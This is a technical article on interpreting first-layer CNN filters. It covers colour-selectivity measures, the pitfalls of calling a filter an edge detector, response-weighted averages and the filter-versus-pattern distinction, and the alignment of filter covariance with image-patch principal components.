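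Both streams receive the same pixels, so pixel statistics can't explain why colour ends up in one of them. The likely cause is that each stream's second layer takes input only from that stream's own first-layer filters, so it helps to have filters that work together in the same stream. *Analysis of Branch Specialization and its Application in Image Decomposition* (2022) notes that researchers have repeatedly observed such specialisation in divided networks.

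### The catalogue of InceptionV1

In 2020 Chris Olah and his collaborators at OpenAI manually sorted the 1,056 units in the first five layers of InceptionV1 into families. They classed most first-layer filters as either Gabor filters or colour-contrast detectors, which compare one colour with a nearly complementary one.

InceptionV1's first-layer filters were messier than those in the other networks Olah's group had studied. The group guessed that the gradient had reached the first layer only weakly, since the network predates batch normalisation and other methods that make deep networks easier to train. They also found that Gabor filters almost always came in pairs, each the negative of the other. The ReLU sets negative responses to zero, so detecting the same edge with light and dark reversed requires a second filter. Units in the next layer combine such pairs and respond to the edge whichever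 side is brighter.

People sorted the filters into these families, and the group said that some families were categories of convenience. A family's size therefore depends partly on where the sorter drew the line between a messy Gabor filter and an unclassified one.

Gorton (2024) later applied sparse autoencoders to the same five layers. These small networks rewrite a layer's activations as combinations of a few features drawn from a larger set. For the first layer, her default setting allowed twice as many features as channels. This method can find patterns spread across several units. Before the ReLU, though, any weighted sum of first-layer responses is the response of a single linear filter of the same size, which one can display like any other filter.

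### Measuring colour selectivity

A simple measure starts from the three weights r, g and b at each position. Their common part affects the response to brightness, and the rest affects the response to colour. The colour share of a filter is

1 − Σₚ (rₚ + gₚ + bₚ)² / (3‖w‖²).

The colour share is 0 for a filter with equal weights in the three channels and 1 for a filter whose three weights sum to zero at every position. A filter with a share of 1 gives the same response, b, to every grey image. The "blue" filter with weights −1, −1 and +1 has a share of 8/9.

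Another measure divides the largest response to a grey grating by the largest response to a coloured grating of the same norm, both without the bias, and subtracts the ratio from one. For the "blue" filter the ratio is 1/3, so the selectivity is 2/3. The first measure uses squared weights and this one doesn't, so their values are not interchangeable.

Neither measure accounts for how much colour varies in photographs. In the whole-object analysis by Alsallakh and colleagues, overall brightness had about seven times the variance of the blue-orange axis. A filter whose weights are divided equally between brightness and blue-orange may look colourful in print, and its colour share is 1/2, but with that ratio only 1/8 of its response variance comes from colour.

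Many filters use a single colour axis at all positions. *Exploiting Linear Structure Within Convolutional Networks for Efficient Evaluation* (2014) used this to speed up a network with 96 first-layer filters of 7×7×3 weights. It replaced each filter with one spatial pattern multiplied by one colour direction, with a small number of directions shared among the filters. The first layer ran 2 to 2.5 times faster, and classification performance fell by less than 1%. This suggests the printed filters vary much more in shape than in colour.

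The number of colour filters also doesn't show how much the network depends on colour. ResNet-18, a later image classifier, gets 69.68% of ImageNet's validation images right. When Alsallakh and colleagues replaced one colour channel with the average of all three, accuracy fell to between 63.7% and 66.6%, depending on the channel. *Revisiting Edge Detection in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) likewise found that networks can achieve most of their performance without absolute colour information. The share of colour filters can also vary with the task. In *Detecting Colorized Images via Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), a network that separates artificially coloured photographs from real ones had first-layer filters that were almost all colour-sensitive, with no apparent orientation.

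### Small, noisy and dead filters

VGG and many later networks use 3×3 filters in the first layer. Along a row of three pixels, the weights are always a combination of a constant (1, 1, 1), a slope (−1, 0, 1) and a bend (1, −2, 1). Combining these horizontally and vertically gives nine patterns per channel. The filters are too small to fit a second stripe, and their orientation tuning is broad. The 3×3 edge filter still has half its maximum gain when four-pixel stripes are turned by 49°.

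It is also hard to tell whether a 3×3 filter is noise. Neighbouring weights are usually similar in a trained filter and uncorrelated in a random one. An 11×11 filter has 220 pairs of adjacent weights in each channel, so the correlation between neighbours in a random filter is typically within about 0.07 of zero. A 3×3 filter has only 12 such pairs, so a random one often has a correlation of 0.3 by chance.

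For small filters, it is more reliable to test the whole layer. Gavrikov and Keuper, in *CNN Filter DB*, collected more than 1.4 billion 3×3 filters from 647 trained networks. They treated each channel separately, so a 3×3×3 filter counts as three. They calculated the principal components of the filters in each layer, with âᵢ as the share of variance along component i, and defined the entropy

H = −Σᵢ âᵢ log₁₀ âᵢ.

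H is 0 if every filter is a scaled copy of one pattern, apart from a common offset. It is log₁₀ 9, or about 0.95, if the variance is spread evenly over all nine components, as it is for a large set of random filters. By their formula, a layer of 64 filters with three channels counts as random if H exceeds about 0.94. But the test can't distinguish noise from a varied set of clean patterns. A layer containing the nine clean patterns above in equal strength, each with both signs, would also reach 0.95.

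The first component accounted for 40% of the variance across all layers in the collection but only 26% for first layers alone, where the smallest component still accounted for 5%. First-layer filters are therefore more varied than most, and no small set of shapes can replace them accurately.

Gavrikov and Keuper also counted filters whose weights were all close to zero. These made up 12% of a layer on average, but 56.5% of layers had less than 1% and 9.9% had more than half. Near-zero weights in one channel of a first-layer filter only mean that the filter ignores that colour. If batch normalisation follows, even a filter with small weights in all three channels can be active, because the normalisation cancels the effect of the filter's norm unless the response variance is almost zero.

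A filter can be dead even if its weights look perfect when plotted. For pixels between 0 and 1, the largest possible response is the sum of the positive weights plus the bias. The edge filter's positive weights sum to 9 and its bias is −1, so its maximum is 8. With the same weights and a bias of −10, the maximum is −1, so the activation is zero for every image.

### What "edge detector" means

People often call an oriented filter an edge detector. The edge filter with a bias of −1 shows what is wrong with the name. Removing a patch's mean brightness doesn't change this filter's response, so before the bias we can write the response as a product:

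w·x = ‖w‖ × contrast × match,

where contrast is the norm of the patch after subtracting its mean, and match is the cosine of the angle between this patch and the filter. The norm of the filter is √18, or 4.24. All patches in the table are grey, with black as 0 and white as 1.

| Patch | Contrast | Match | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Columns of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 | 1.27 | 1.00 | 4.4 |
| Columns of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 | 0.42 | 1.00 | 0.8 |
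| One black column, two white columns | 2.45 | 0.87 | 8.0 |
| White 2×2 corner on black | 2.58 | 0.55 | 5.0 |
| White dot on black, middle right | 1.63 | 0.43 | 2.0 |
| White middle column on black | 2.45 | 0 | 0 |

The faint edge matches the filter perfectly but activates it less than a single white dot does. The last patch contains two strong edges but gives no activation, because their contributions cancel. The first patch could be part of a soft edge or of four-pixel stripes, since the two are identical within three pixels. Even coloured noise, with every value drawn at random between 0 and 1, activates the filter in about a fifth of patches, and about 7% of patches activate it more strongly than the faint edge does.

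Dividing the response by the contrast would leave only the match, but in a nearly blank region the match depends mostly on noise. *A trainable monogenic ConvNet layer robust in front of large contrast changes* (2021) takes a related approach. Its first layer calculates the local phase and orientation of the image, which, unlike the response of an ordinary convolutional filter, should stay the same when brightness and contrast change. The experiments supported this prediction.

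Automatic labels also leave it unclear what a filter detects. Researchers at MIT CSAIL compared the regions where each of 96 first-layer units was highly active with regions that people had labelled in images. They scored each pair by dividing the area of overlap by the total area the two regions cover. Only 13 units reached the threshold of 0.04, and the best score was 0.11. The labels included "red", "veined" and, for one unit, "sky". With overlaps this small, the "sky" unit is more likely to respond to a simple property of many skies, such as their colour, than to sky itself.

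In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) set a higher standard of evidence for what they call curve detectors, which are units in a later layer. They give seven kinds of evidence, including responses to artificial curves, the images that excite each unit, how later units use it, and a copy of the detector with weights set by hand. They conclude that any other stimuli that activate these units are either rare or produce weaker activations.

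In the table, a white corner activates the 3×3 edge filter more strongly than a soft edge does, so patterns other than edges don't always produce weaker activations. Edges could still cause most of the filter's strong activations if the other patterns are rare. That depends on how often photographs contain edges, corners, dots and stripes at high contrast, which can't be determined from the weights.

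## Reading a filter from the images that excite it

Researchers run a filter on photographs to find out whether edges, corners or stripes cause most of its strong activations. They display its activations as an image, collect the patches that activate it most, average many patches, or predict the activations from simple measures of the pixels. The result of each method depends on the photographs as well as the filter's weights.

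### Activation maps

An activation map displayed as a grey image next to the photograph shows where the activation is high. For a photograph of a white door in a dark wall, the earlier edge filter, with −1 on the left and +1 on the right, produces a map that is bright along the left side of the door, where dark changes to light, and black along the right side, where the ReLU sets the negative responses to zero.

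Very different filters also produce maps that show the outlines of objects. A filter that averages brightness produces a slightly blurred copy of the photograph, outlines included. A filter with random weights that sum to zero gives values near zero in smooth regions and larger values at boundaries. Visible outlines in a map are therefore weak evidence that the filter is an edge detector.

### Top-activating patches

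A program can also run the filter over thousands of photographs and keep the patches with the highest activations. It usually keeps at most one patch per photograph, because neighbouring patches are nearly identical. The resulting gallery is easy to inspect, but most of its patches have high contrast.

The earlier mixture contained busy patches (one fifth of the total, with response variance 3) and smooth ones (variance 0.5). Busy patches produce 99.9% of the responses more than three overall standard deviations above the mean, so a smooth patch almost never appears in the gallery, however well its shape fits the filter.

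Contrast matching removes this bias. One way to do this is to leave out nearly blank patches and rank the rest by how well they match the filter instead of by their activation. The faint edge from the earlier table then ranks above the white dot.

The other way is to keep the original gallery and pair each patch with a random patch of the same contrast. If 80% of the top patches contain an edge but so do 75% of the matched patches, contrast explains nearly all of the edges in the gallery. This comparison shows which shapes activate the filter when contrast is equal, though the original gallery still shows what activates it most in these photographs.

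### Response-weighted averages

A response-weighted average multiplies each patch by its activation a and averages the products, so it uses all the activations, whereas a gallery uses only the extreme ones. Neuroscientists call this method reverse correlation. They show an animal random images and average the ones that came just before a neuron's spikes, the brief electrical pulses it uses to signal. *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks* (Borji and Lin, 2019) reports that researchers have used such averages to characterise cells in the retina and the primary visual cortex.

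The average looks like a picture of the filter, but for photographs it generally isn't one. To see why, subtract the mean patch, so that E[x] = 0, and write r = w·x and σ² = wᵀSw. Every patch splits into a part that follows r and a remainder e:

x = (Sw/σ²) r + e.

The covariance between x and r is Sw, so e is uncorrelated with r. If the patches are Gaussian, e is also independent of r. The activation depends on the patch only through r, so e averages to zero whatever the activation is. This leaves

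E[a x] = (Sw/σ²) E[a r] = c Sw.

The nonlinearity affects only the number c. For a ReLU with bias b, c equals Φ(b/σ), the fraction of patches with a positive activation. The average is therefore proportional to Sw both before and after the ReLU. The same split shows that the average of the patches with a given response r is (r/σ²)Sw, so averaging a gallery of top patches produces the same picture.

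For two pixels with variance 1 and covariance 0.9, the averages are as follows, apart from the factor c.

| Filter w | Average Sw |
|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0.9) |
| (1, −0.9) | (0.19, 0) |
| (1, 1) | (1.9, 1.9) |
| (1, −1) | (0.1, −0.1) |

The filter (1, 0) gives the second pixel no weight, yet that pixel is almost as bright as the first in the average, because bright pixels usually have bright neighbours. The filter (1, −0.9) uses both pixels, but the second does not appear in its average. Only the sum and difference filters match their averages up to scale, because they are principal components, for which Sw = λw.

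Larger filters can mislead in the same way. Suppose the correlation in a row of pixels is 0.9 between neighbours and 0.81 two pixels apart. The filter (−1, 2, −1) compares a pixel with its two neighbours, but its average is (−0.01, 0.2, −0.01), a bright dot with almost no darkening on either side.

An average can also extend beyond the filter. For (−1, 0, 1), averaging seven pixels instead of three gives

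(−0.15, −0.17, −0.19, 0, 0.19, 0.17, 0.15).

This looks like a broad step from dark to light, although the filter uses only two of the seven pixels. The rest of the step comes from the correlation between neighbouring pixels.

### Filters and patterns

Brain researchers have the same problem when they interpret the weights of a decoder, a model that predicts what a person is seeing or doing from many measurement channels. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with two channels. The first records a brain signal plus a strong distractor, such as the heartbeat, and the second records only the distractor. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal, so the best weights are (1, −1). Someone who took a large weight as evidence of the signal would wrongly conclude that the second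 channel contains it.

In their other two-channel example, the averages for two experimental conditions differ only in the first channel. The first channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the condition, and the second has a correlation of 0.04. The best linear combination of the two reaches 0.92 and gives the second channel twice the weight of the first, because the second helps cancel noise.

Haufe and colleagues call the weights w a filter. They call the covariance between the channels and the output a pattern, and it is proportional to Sw. In both examples the pattern is proportional to (1, 0), which correctly shows that only the first channel contains the signal. They give the example of a surgeon, who needs the pattern to decide where to cut. A device that only has to decode the signal needs the filter. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* uses the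 same conversion from filters to patterns on magnetic recordings of brain activity.

In image filters, likewise, the weights w show which pixels enter the computation, while the pattern Sw shows which image content accompanies a high activation. With the filter (1, −0.9), the second pixel affects every response, but on average it is no brighter or darker than usual when the response is high.

A pattern can also depend on which other filters the analysis includes. For several filters, the columns of a matrix W, Haufe and colleagues calculate the patterns jointly as

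A = S W (WᵀSW)⁻¹.

The joint calculation divides shared image content between the filters. On its own, the filter (1, 0) has a pattern proportional to (1, 0.9). When it is analysed together with (0, 1), its pattern is (1, 0), because the second filter now accounts for the variation in the second pixel. A published pattern is therefore ambiguous unless the researchers state whether they calculated it for one filter or for the whole layer.

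### Getting the weights back

Multiplying the average by the inverse covariance recovers the filter w, since S⁻¹Sw = w. In the two-pixel example, the inverse turns (1, 0.9) into (1, 0), and (0.19, 0) into (1, −0.9). Borji and Lin note that this correction is equivalent to least-squares regression of the responses on the pixels.

The correction also amplifies errors in the average. Suppose a small sample gives the average (1, 0.95) instead of (1, 0.9). The corrected weights are then (0.76, 0.26) instead of (1, 0), so an error of 0.05 in the average becomes an error of about 0.25 in each weight. This happens because the inverse divides the sum component by 1.9 but the difference component by 0.1, which multiplies any error in the difference by 10.

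Using more patches reduces the error in the average, but the error remains uneven. Along a component with variance λ, the sampling error of the average is roughly proportional to √λ, so after division by λ it is proportional to 1/√λ. For photographs with a 1/k² spectrum, the error after division grows in proportion to spatial frequency, so corrected averages often look grainy.

A common remedy, ridge regression, adds a constant to every variance before the inversion. A constant of 0.1 roughly halves the effect of the error in the example. But with that constant, the exact average (1, 0.9) gives weights of (0.73, 0.23), so some of the original distortion returns.

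The weights of a first-layer filter are already available, so nobody needs such estimates to read them. If someone wanted to recover them from activations, solving linear equations would be easier than averaging. Wherever the ReLU output is positive, the activation equals w·x + b exactly. For a 3×3×3 filter, 28 active patches are enough to solve for the 27 weights and the bias, provided the equations are linearly independent. The patches don't have to be Gaussian. This works because the network's activations contain no random noise, whereas a biological neuron can respond differently each time it receives the same image.

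### Photographs and white noise

The derivation of Sw assumed Gaussian patches. Sharpee, Rust and Bialek point out in *Analyzing neural responses to natural signals* that natural images are not Gaussian and that reverse correlation is guaranteed to work only for Gaussian inputs. Correcting for the covariance is therefore not enough to guarantee that it works on natural images.

Differences in contrast alone don't cause this problem. If busy patches have a larger variance than smooth ones but the same correlations, the average is still proportional to Sw. But suppose the correlation between the two pixels is 0.98 in smooth patches and 0.85 in busy ones, with the same variances and proportions as before. The overall correlation is still about 0.9. For the filter (1, 0) with a bias of −1, most of the activation comes from busy patches, so the average is about (1, 0.87). Multiplying by the inverse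 of the overall covariance gives weights in the ratio 1 to −0.15, although the filter's actual weight on the second pixel is zero. With a bias of zero, the filter is active equally often in both groups and this error disappears.

Sharpee and colleagues propose a method that doesn't need Gaussian inputs. For a candidate direction v, it compares the distribution of t = v·x over all images with its distribution over the images that trigger a spike. The difference between the two is

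I(v) = ∫ P(t | spike) log₂ [P(t | spike) / P(t)] dt,

the information that t carries about the spike. If the neuron's response depends on a single direction, the information is greatest when v points in that direction. A program searches for the maximum by making small improvements to v, with occasional random steps so that it doesn't get stuck. The response can be an arbitrary nonlinear function of the projection, but the search is harder than calculating an average. If the neuron uses several directions and the pixels are correlated, a search for fewer directions can also give a wrong answer.

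Replacing the photographs with white noise avoids the difficulty. The noise pixels are independent and have equal variance, so S is a multiple of the identity and, for Gaussian noise, the average is proportional to w. For a filter with 27 weights and a bias of zero, about 2,600 independent noise patches are enough for a correlation of 0.99 between the average and the filter. This average contains no information about which photographs activate the filter.

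Borji and Lin applied the idea to whole classifiers. They showed a million white-noise images to a convolutional network that recognised 99.2% of handwritten test digits, and averaged the images it assigned to each digit. The averages for 0 to 7 were easy to recognise. When the researchers used the ten averages as templates, they classified 25.8% of real digits correctly, compared with 10% by chance. The averages for logistic regression, a linear classifier, didn't look like digits but reached 47.6%. An average's appearance is therefore a poor measure of its usefulness as a template.

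The same study used artificial images built from principal components of the training digits. The averages then looked more like digits, and their accuracy rose to 35.5%. Borji and Lin suggest using such images to reduce the number of samples needed. But the pixels of these images are correlated, so their covariance also shapes the averages, and some of the resemblance to digits may come from the images instead of the network. On CIFAR-10, a similar change lowered the accuracy from 23.7% to 21.7%.

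### Predicting activations from pixel measures

Instead of using all the pixels, researchers can predict a filter's activation from a few measures of each patch. Typical choices are its brightness (the mean pixel value), its contrast and its gradient strength,

G = √(gₓ² + gᵧ²),

where gₓ and gᵧ are the horizontal and vertical differences in brightness. The usual score is the share of the activation's variance that the measures explain.

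This share can be small even for a perfect edge filter. Suppose the filter's response is exactly gₓ, its bias is zero, and gₓ and gᵧ are independent Gaussian variables with equal variance. Gradient strength G then explains only 13% of the variance of the activation, because G is the same for edges of every orientation, while the filter is active only when brightness increases from left to right. The activations of four such filters, one for each direction, add up to |gₓ| + |gᵧ|, and G explains 96% of the variance of this sum. Gradient strength therefore describes a group of edge filters better than a single one, for which the signed differences gₓ and gᵧ are better predictors.

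A correlation with gradient strength can also arise from contrast alone. In the mixture of smooth and busy patches, the edge filter's activation correlates with G at 0.44. A filter whose response is independent of gₓ and gᵧ within each group of patches still correlates with G at 0.17, because busy patches raise both its activation and the gradient strength.

Including several measures in one regression helps to separate their effects. For example, stronger light raises both the brightness of a scene and the differences between its pixels, so the activation of an edge filter can correlate with brightness even though its weights sum to zero. If the regression also includes gₓ and gᵧ, the brightness coefficient should be close to zero. As with filters and patterns, the simple correlation shows what accompanies the activation, while the regression coefficient comes closer to showing what the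 filter uses. When two measures are nearly the same, as contrast and gradient strength often are in a 3×3 patch, their coefficients become unreliable for the same reason that S⁻¹ amplifies noise.

### When a paper labels its maps "edges"

Applied papers often print activation maps to show what a network has learned. *A Compact and Efficient 1.251 Million Parameter Machine Learning CNN Model PD36-C* (Sherifi, Rustemi and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained to recognise plant diseases from photographs of leaves. The paper prints the first 16 maps from each of the eight convolutional layers for one chosen test image, with every map scaled to run from 0 to 1. It describes the first two layers as "broad edge and color-gradient detectors" and the whole figure as qualitative evidence of a meaningful hierarchy of features.

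In *CNN-Based Retinal OCT Classification*, Sherifi, Halili and Kasa-Halili (2026) did much the same for ED126-A, a network that classifies cross-sectional retinal scans. They also printed 16 maps per layer and concluded that the first two layers mainly represent "edges and retinal-layer boundaries".

Some of these filters probably respond to edges, as first-layer filters in many networks do, but the maps are weak evidence of this. The leaf's outline and the retina's layers would also appear in maps of untrained filters. Neither paper describes a comparison with an untrained network.

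Scaling each map separately removes further information. The program replaces each activation a by

(a − min)/(max − min),

where min and max are the smallest and largest values in that map. A channel with activations between 0 and 8 and a channel with activations between 0 and 0.008 can look identical. So can a channel that varies between 5.0 and 5.1, which is almost constant. The edge filter from earlier has an activation of 8.0 at a sharp black-and-white edge and 0.8 at a faint one, but in an image with only faint edges, the scaling displays the 0.8 as 1.

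Both networks use batch normalisation, so the scaling also hides differences in strength that the channels acquired in training. In ED126-A, Sherifi and colleagues saw no uniformly inactive filter among the 128 maps they printed. They don't say how they scaled the maps, but if they scaled each one separately, any map that wasn't exactly constant would have shown some structure.

The figures show only the first 16 of the 32 first-layer filters in each network. Because the order of the filters is arbitrary, these 16 are about as good as a random sample, which would rarely miss a common type of filter. But a random sample of 16 would miss a single unusual filter half the time, and if three of the 32 filters were dead, it would miss all three with a probability of 11%. Across all eight layers, the 128 maps cover only 13% of ED126-A's 960 filters.

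A better test of the label would use many images and all 32 filters. It would compare each filter's activation on patches that contain a straight edge with its activation on patches of similar contrast that contain dots, corners or texture. It would then repeat the comparison with the untrained network and with the sign-flipped filters described earlier, which have the same response variance. If the trained filters separate edges from the other patches better than both sets of controls, "edge detector" is a reasonable label. If all three do equally well, the result reflects the images and the frequencies the filters respond to. Printing the first-layer weights would also help, and there are only 32 × 9 = 288 of them because ED126-A takes grey images.

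The label "retinal-layer boundaries" needs a different test. A filter in ED126-A's first layer covers 3×3 pixels of a 224×224 scan, and a filter in the second layer effectively covers 5×5. Neither can distinguish a retinal boundary from any other edge with the same pixel values. If most strong edges in these scans are retinal boundaries, the label could still correctly describe the pattern, meaning the content that accompanies high activations. To check this, an expert could mark the boundaries in a set of scans, and a program could compare how often the top-activating patches and other patches of the same contrast lie on them.

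## Alignment: when filters and image patches share principal components

The filters of a first layer are vectors of the same length as the patches they act on, so they have a covariance matrix too. For K filters w₁ to w_K with mean filter w̄, it is

C = (1/K) Σₖ (wₖ − w̄)(wₖ − w̄)ᵀ.

Comparing C with the patch covariance S tests the layer as a whole, without asking what any single filter detects.

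*What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (Maennel, Alabdulmohsin et al., 2020) defines C as aligned with S if every eigenspace of S lies inside an eigenspace of C. An eigenspace contains all the eigenvectors that share one variance. If all the variances differ, as they almost always do in measured data, alignment means that C and S have the same eigenvectors. The filters' projections on different principal components of the patches are then uncorrelated. The variances don't have to match, so an aligned layer can vary most in the directions in which the patches vary least.

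The principal components of the two grey pixels from earlier are their sum and their difference. Suppose a layer has the four filters (3, 1), (1, 3), (−3, −1) and (−1, −3). The variance of the weights is 5 for each pixel and their covariance is 3, so the eigenvectors of C are also the sum and the difference, with variances 8 and 2. The layer is perfectly aligned with the patches, although each filter weights one pixel three times as heavily as the other and none is a sum or difference filter.

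Single filters can therefore resemble principal components without the layer being aligned. Alsallakh and colleagues found that AlexNet's colour filters follow the colour axes of ImageNet patches, but this doesn't establish that the layer is aligned.

### The misalignment score

Maennel and colleagues measure how far a layer is from alignment. If the patch components u₁ to u_d have distinct variances, their score is

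M = Σᵢ √[(uᵢᵀC uᵢ)(uᵢᵀC⁻¹uᵢ)] − d,

where d is the number of weights in a filter, or 27 for a 3×3×3 filter. Each square root is 1 if uᵢ is an eigenvector of C and larger otherwise, so a perfectly aligned layer scores 0. The product under the root equals 1/(1 − Rᵢ²), where Rᵢ² is the share of the variance of the filters' projections on uᵢ that their projections on the other components can predict.

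Suppose the filter weights on two pixels each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9. Along the sum of the two pixels, the covariance matrix C has variance 1.9 and its inverse has 1/1.9, so the product is 1. The product is also 1 along the difference, so the score is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. Along either single pixel, C has variance 1 and its inverse has 1/0.19 = 5.26. The square root of their product is 2.29, so the score against the single-pixel axes is 2 × 2.29 − 2, or about 2.59.

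| Filter covariance | Score against sum and difference | Score against single pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Equal variances, correlation 0.9 | 0 | 2.59 |
| The four filters above, correlation 0.6 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Equal variances, correlation 0 | 0 | 0 |

The angle between matching eigenvectors would be a simpler measure, but it becomes unreliable when two variances are close. With a correlation of 0.05, the eigenvectors of C are at 45° to the single-pixel axes, but establishing this would take thousands of filters. The score is only 0.0025, since the two covariances are almost impossible to tell apart.

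### Why a random basis is needed

A score of 0 can be misleading, as the last row of the table shows. An untrained layer counts as aligned with photographs, X-rays and noise alike because its independent random weights have equal variance in every direction. C is therefore a multiple of the identity matrix, every vector is an eigenvector of it, and the score is 0 against any set of axes. A layer made of the principal components themselves also scores 0 against any set of axes if all the components have the same norm and each appears with both signs.

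Maennel and colleagues also calculated the score with a random set of perpendicular axes in place of the patch components, because filters with no preferred directions would score low on any axes. If the score is low for the patch components but high for the random axes, the filters have preferred directions and the patches share them.

Even an aligned layer doesn't score 0 in practice, because a finite number of filters gives only an estimate of C. For Gaussian filters with 27 weights, the expected score is about 1.5 with 256 filters and about 8.5 with 64. These numbers are the same for random filters and perfectly aligned ones, so a published score should be reported with the number of filters.

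A random basis is also an easy control to beat for photographs. On the ring of four pixels, every stationary covariance has the same four waves as its principal components. Filters whose statistics are roughly the same at every position in the patch would therefore nearly align with any stationary images, even ones the network has never seen. Comparing the filters with plain cosine waves, or with the principal components of a different image collection, would show whether they align more closely with their own training images.

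### The symmetry proof

Maennel and colleagues prove that alignment occurs under certain conditions, whatever the architecture above the first layer. The proof uses a matrix G that reverses the sign of one principal component and leaves the others unchanged. In the two-pixel example, reversing the sign of the difference between the pixels swaps them.

Suppose the patches are Gaussian with mean zero. Then the reversed patch Gx is as probable as x. If the initial weights come from a distribution with no preferred direction, such as independent Gaussians, Gw is as probable as w. If the labels are random, the reversed patches are as likely as the originals to carry the same labels.

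If two training runs differ only in that one starts with all patches and filters reversed, both runs have the same responses and errors. This is because the later layers depend on a patch x only through each filter's response w·x, and reversal, written G, preserves that response: (Gw)·(Gx) = w·x. Each step of gradient descent therefore applies the reversed update to the reversed filters, and the final filters of one run are the reverse of the other's.

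Every trained filter w thus has an equally probable counterpart Gw. In the two-pixel example, (3, 1) is as likely as (1, 3). The product (w·uᵢ)(w·uⱼ) has opposite signs for a filter and its counterpart, so its average over all runs is zero. Since this holds for every pair of components, the patch components are eigenvectors of the filter covariance. If several components have the same variance, like the sine and cosine waves on the ring, G can be any rotation among them, so the filters must vary equally along all of them.

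### The premises that real training breaks

| Premise | Ordinary training |
|---|---|
| Patches are Gaussian with mean zero | Photographs have heavy tails and edges |
| Patches in one image don't overlap and are independent | They usually overlap, and neighbours are similar |
| Initial weights have no preferred direction | True of Gaussian weights, but not of uniform ones |
| Labels are random | Labels describe the image |
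| The optimiser treats all directions alike | True of gradient descent, but not of Adam |
| The covariance is an average over runs, or the layer is infinitely wide | Usually one run with a few dozen filters |

Some violations of the proof's assumptions matter less than others. Uniform initial weights are the standard in PyTorch (Trockman, Willmott and Kolter, 2022, *Understanding the Covariance Structure of Convolutional Filters*). Their distribution is not rotationally symmetric, but their covariance is still isotropic. Real labels are a more obvious violation, but Maennel and colleagues argue that small patches are nearly independent of them. Chowers and Weiss supported this for CIFAR-10 and for ten ImageNet classes, where the correlation between each class label and the strength of each patch component was close to zero. This makes alignment with real labels plausible but does not prove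 it, because the proof requires independence, not just zero correlation.

Luo and Shen (2026), in *Language-Pretraining-Induced Bias*, state the theorem for any input distribution with a given covariance. They argue that directions of larger variance receive larger updates, so the weights turn towards those directions. But the symmetry argument doesn't cover every such distribution. For example, a patch's projection on the second component could always equal the square of its projection on the first, minus a constant. The two projections can be uncorrelated, yet reversing the sign of the second produces patches that never occur in the data.

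To find out which violation matters most, Maennel and colleagues started from the ideal case and added the features of real images one at a time. They trained small convolutional networks on random labels and plotted how strongly the filters varied along each patch component. Gaussian patches gave a smooth curve. The curve barely changed when they used a different covariance for each position in the image, or when they used real CIFAR-10 patches shuffled between images so that neighbours no longer fitted together. It changed clearly only when the patches came from intact images, and it changed further when they overlapped. Correlation between neighbouring patches therefore distorted the result more than the patches' non-Gaussian distribution did. The experiment measured filter strengths and not the misalignment score, so it gives less evidence about the filters' directions.

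### Adam depends on the pixel axes

The proof also covers momentum but not AdaGrad or Adam, although Maennel and colleagues write that it covers all three. Adam scales each weight's step by a running measure of that weight's gradients, so its steps depend on which axes the weights are measured along. The 2024 paper *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* proves that rotating the problem rotates gradient descent's path in the same way, and illustrates that this doesn't hold for Adam.

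In *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?*, DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett (2025) trained a small network to separate two classes of points in a plane. When they trained it with Adam, rotating the points by less than 6° changed the learned boundary from a curve to a straight line.

Adam does respect some symmetries. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) compared training runs before and after a change of axes in a matrix-fitting problem. After up to 40 steps with Adam, the relative difference between corresponding parameters was at most 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁶ when the change only reordered the axes and reversed some of them, but it reached 0.91 for a general rotation. With gradient descent, the difference stayed below 10⁻¹⁵ for both kinds of change.

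The two-pixel proof therefore still holds under Adam, since reversing the difference only swaps the two pixels. In a larger patch, reversing a single wave usually mixes many pixels, so the argument fails. Whether filters trained with Adam are misaligned in practice remains open. This does not affect the experiments of Maennel and colleagues, who trained with gradient descent and momentum.

### Alignment in trained networks

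Maennel and colleagues trained a network on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, once with the real labels and once with random ones. The network had 256 first-layer filters of 3×3×3 weights, followed by a dense layer of 64 units. Over 40 epochs (passes through the training images), the filters' misalignment with the patch components stayed much smaller than their misalignment with the random basis. They computed the filter covariance from a single run, so alignment appeared without the averaging over runs that the proof requires.

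They also trained 70 wide ResNets, which are much deeper networks, on CIFAR-10 with random labels. Each had 64 first-layer filters, enlarged to 5×5 to make their patterns easier to see. Each of the ten strongest eigenvectors of the pooled filter covariance matched either one patch component or a weighted combination of two. A match required a cosine above 0.4 with each component involved. A random direction in the 75 dimensions of a 5×5×3 patch would reach this threshold with at least one component only about 3% of the time, although a smooth pattern would reach it more easily.

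Printed individually, the filters of these networks didn't resemble the components. The similarity became visible only in the eigenvectors of thousands of filters.

Some of those eigenvectors were hard to measure. When the researchers divided 60 of the networks into two groups of 30, with 1,920 filters per group, the strongest eigenvectors of the two groups had a cosine of 0.974. For the eleventh, the cosine was 0.598, an angle of 53°. The estimates of the patch components were much more certain, with cosines above 0.975 throughout, because they came from about 27 million patches in each half of the data.

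Close variances caused part of the mismatch between individual eigenvectors. The fifth and sixth filter variances were 0.107 and 0.104, and the fifth eigenvector of one group was mostly a mixture of the fifth and sixth of the other, though the two eigenvectors spanned nearly the same plane in both groups. Close variances also explain the combinations of two patch components in the ResNet comparison, where the eigenvectors with the two largest filter variances were rotated versions of the same pair of components.

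### A description based on gradients

In *Mechanism of feature learning in convolutional neural networks*, Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2023) relate the filters to the network's output rather than to the pixel covariance. For each patch, they take the gradient g of the output with respect to the patch's pixels. They propose that the average of ggᵀ over patches is proportional to WᵀW, where the rows of W are the filters. The correlation between the two matrices was above 0.9 in every convolutional layer of AlexNet and VGG13, a 13-layer network, both trained on ImageNet.

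Part of this agreement follows from the definition. A patch x affects the network only through the responses Wx, so g = Wᵀh, where h is the gradient with respect to the responses. The average of ggᵀ is then WᵀHW, where H is the average of hhᵀ. If H is a multiple of the identity, this average is proportional to WᵀW for any filters. But the correlation was lower in untrained networks, so training also contributes to the agreement.

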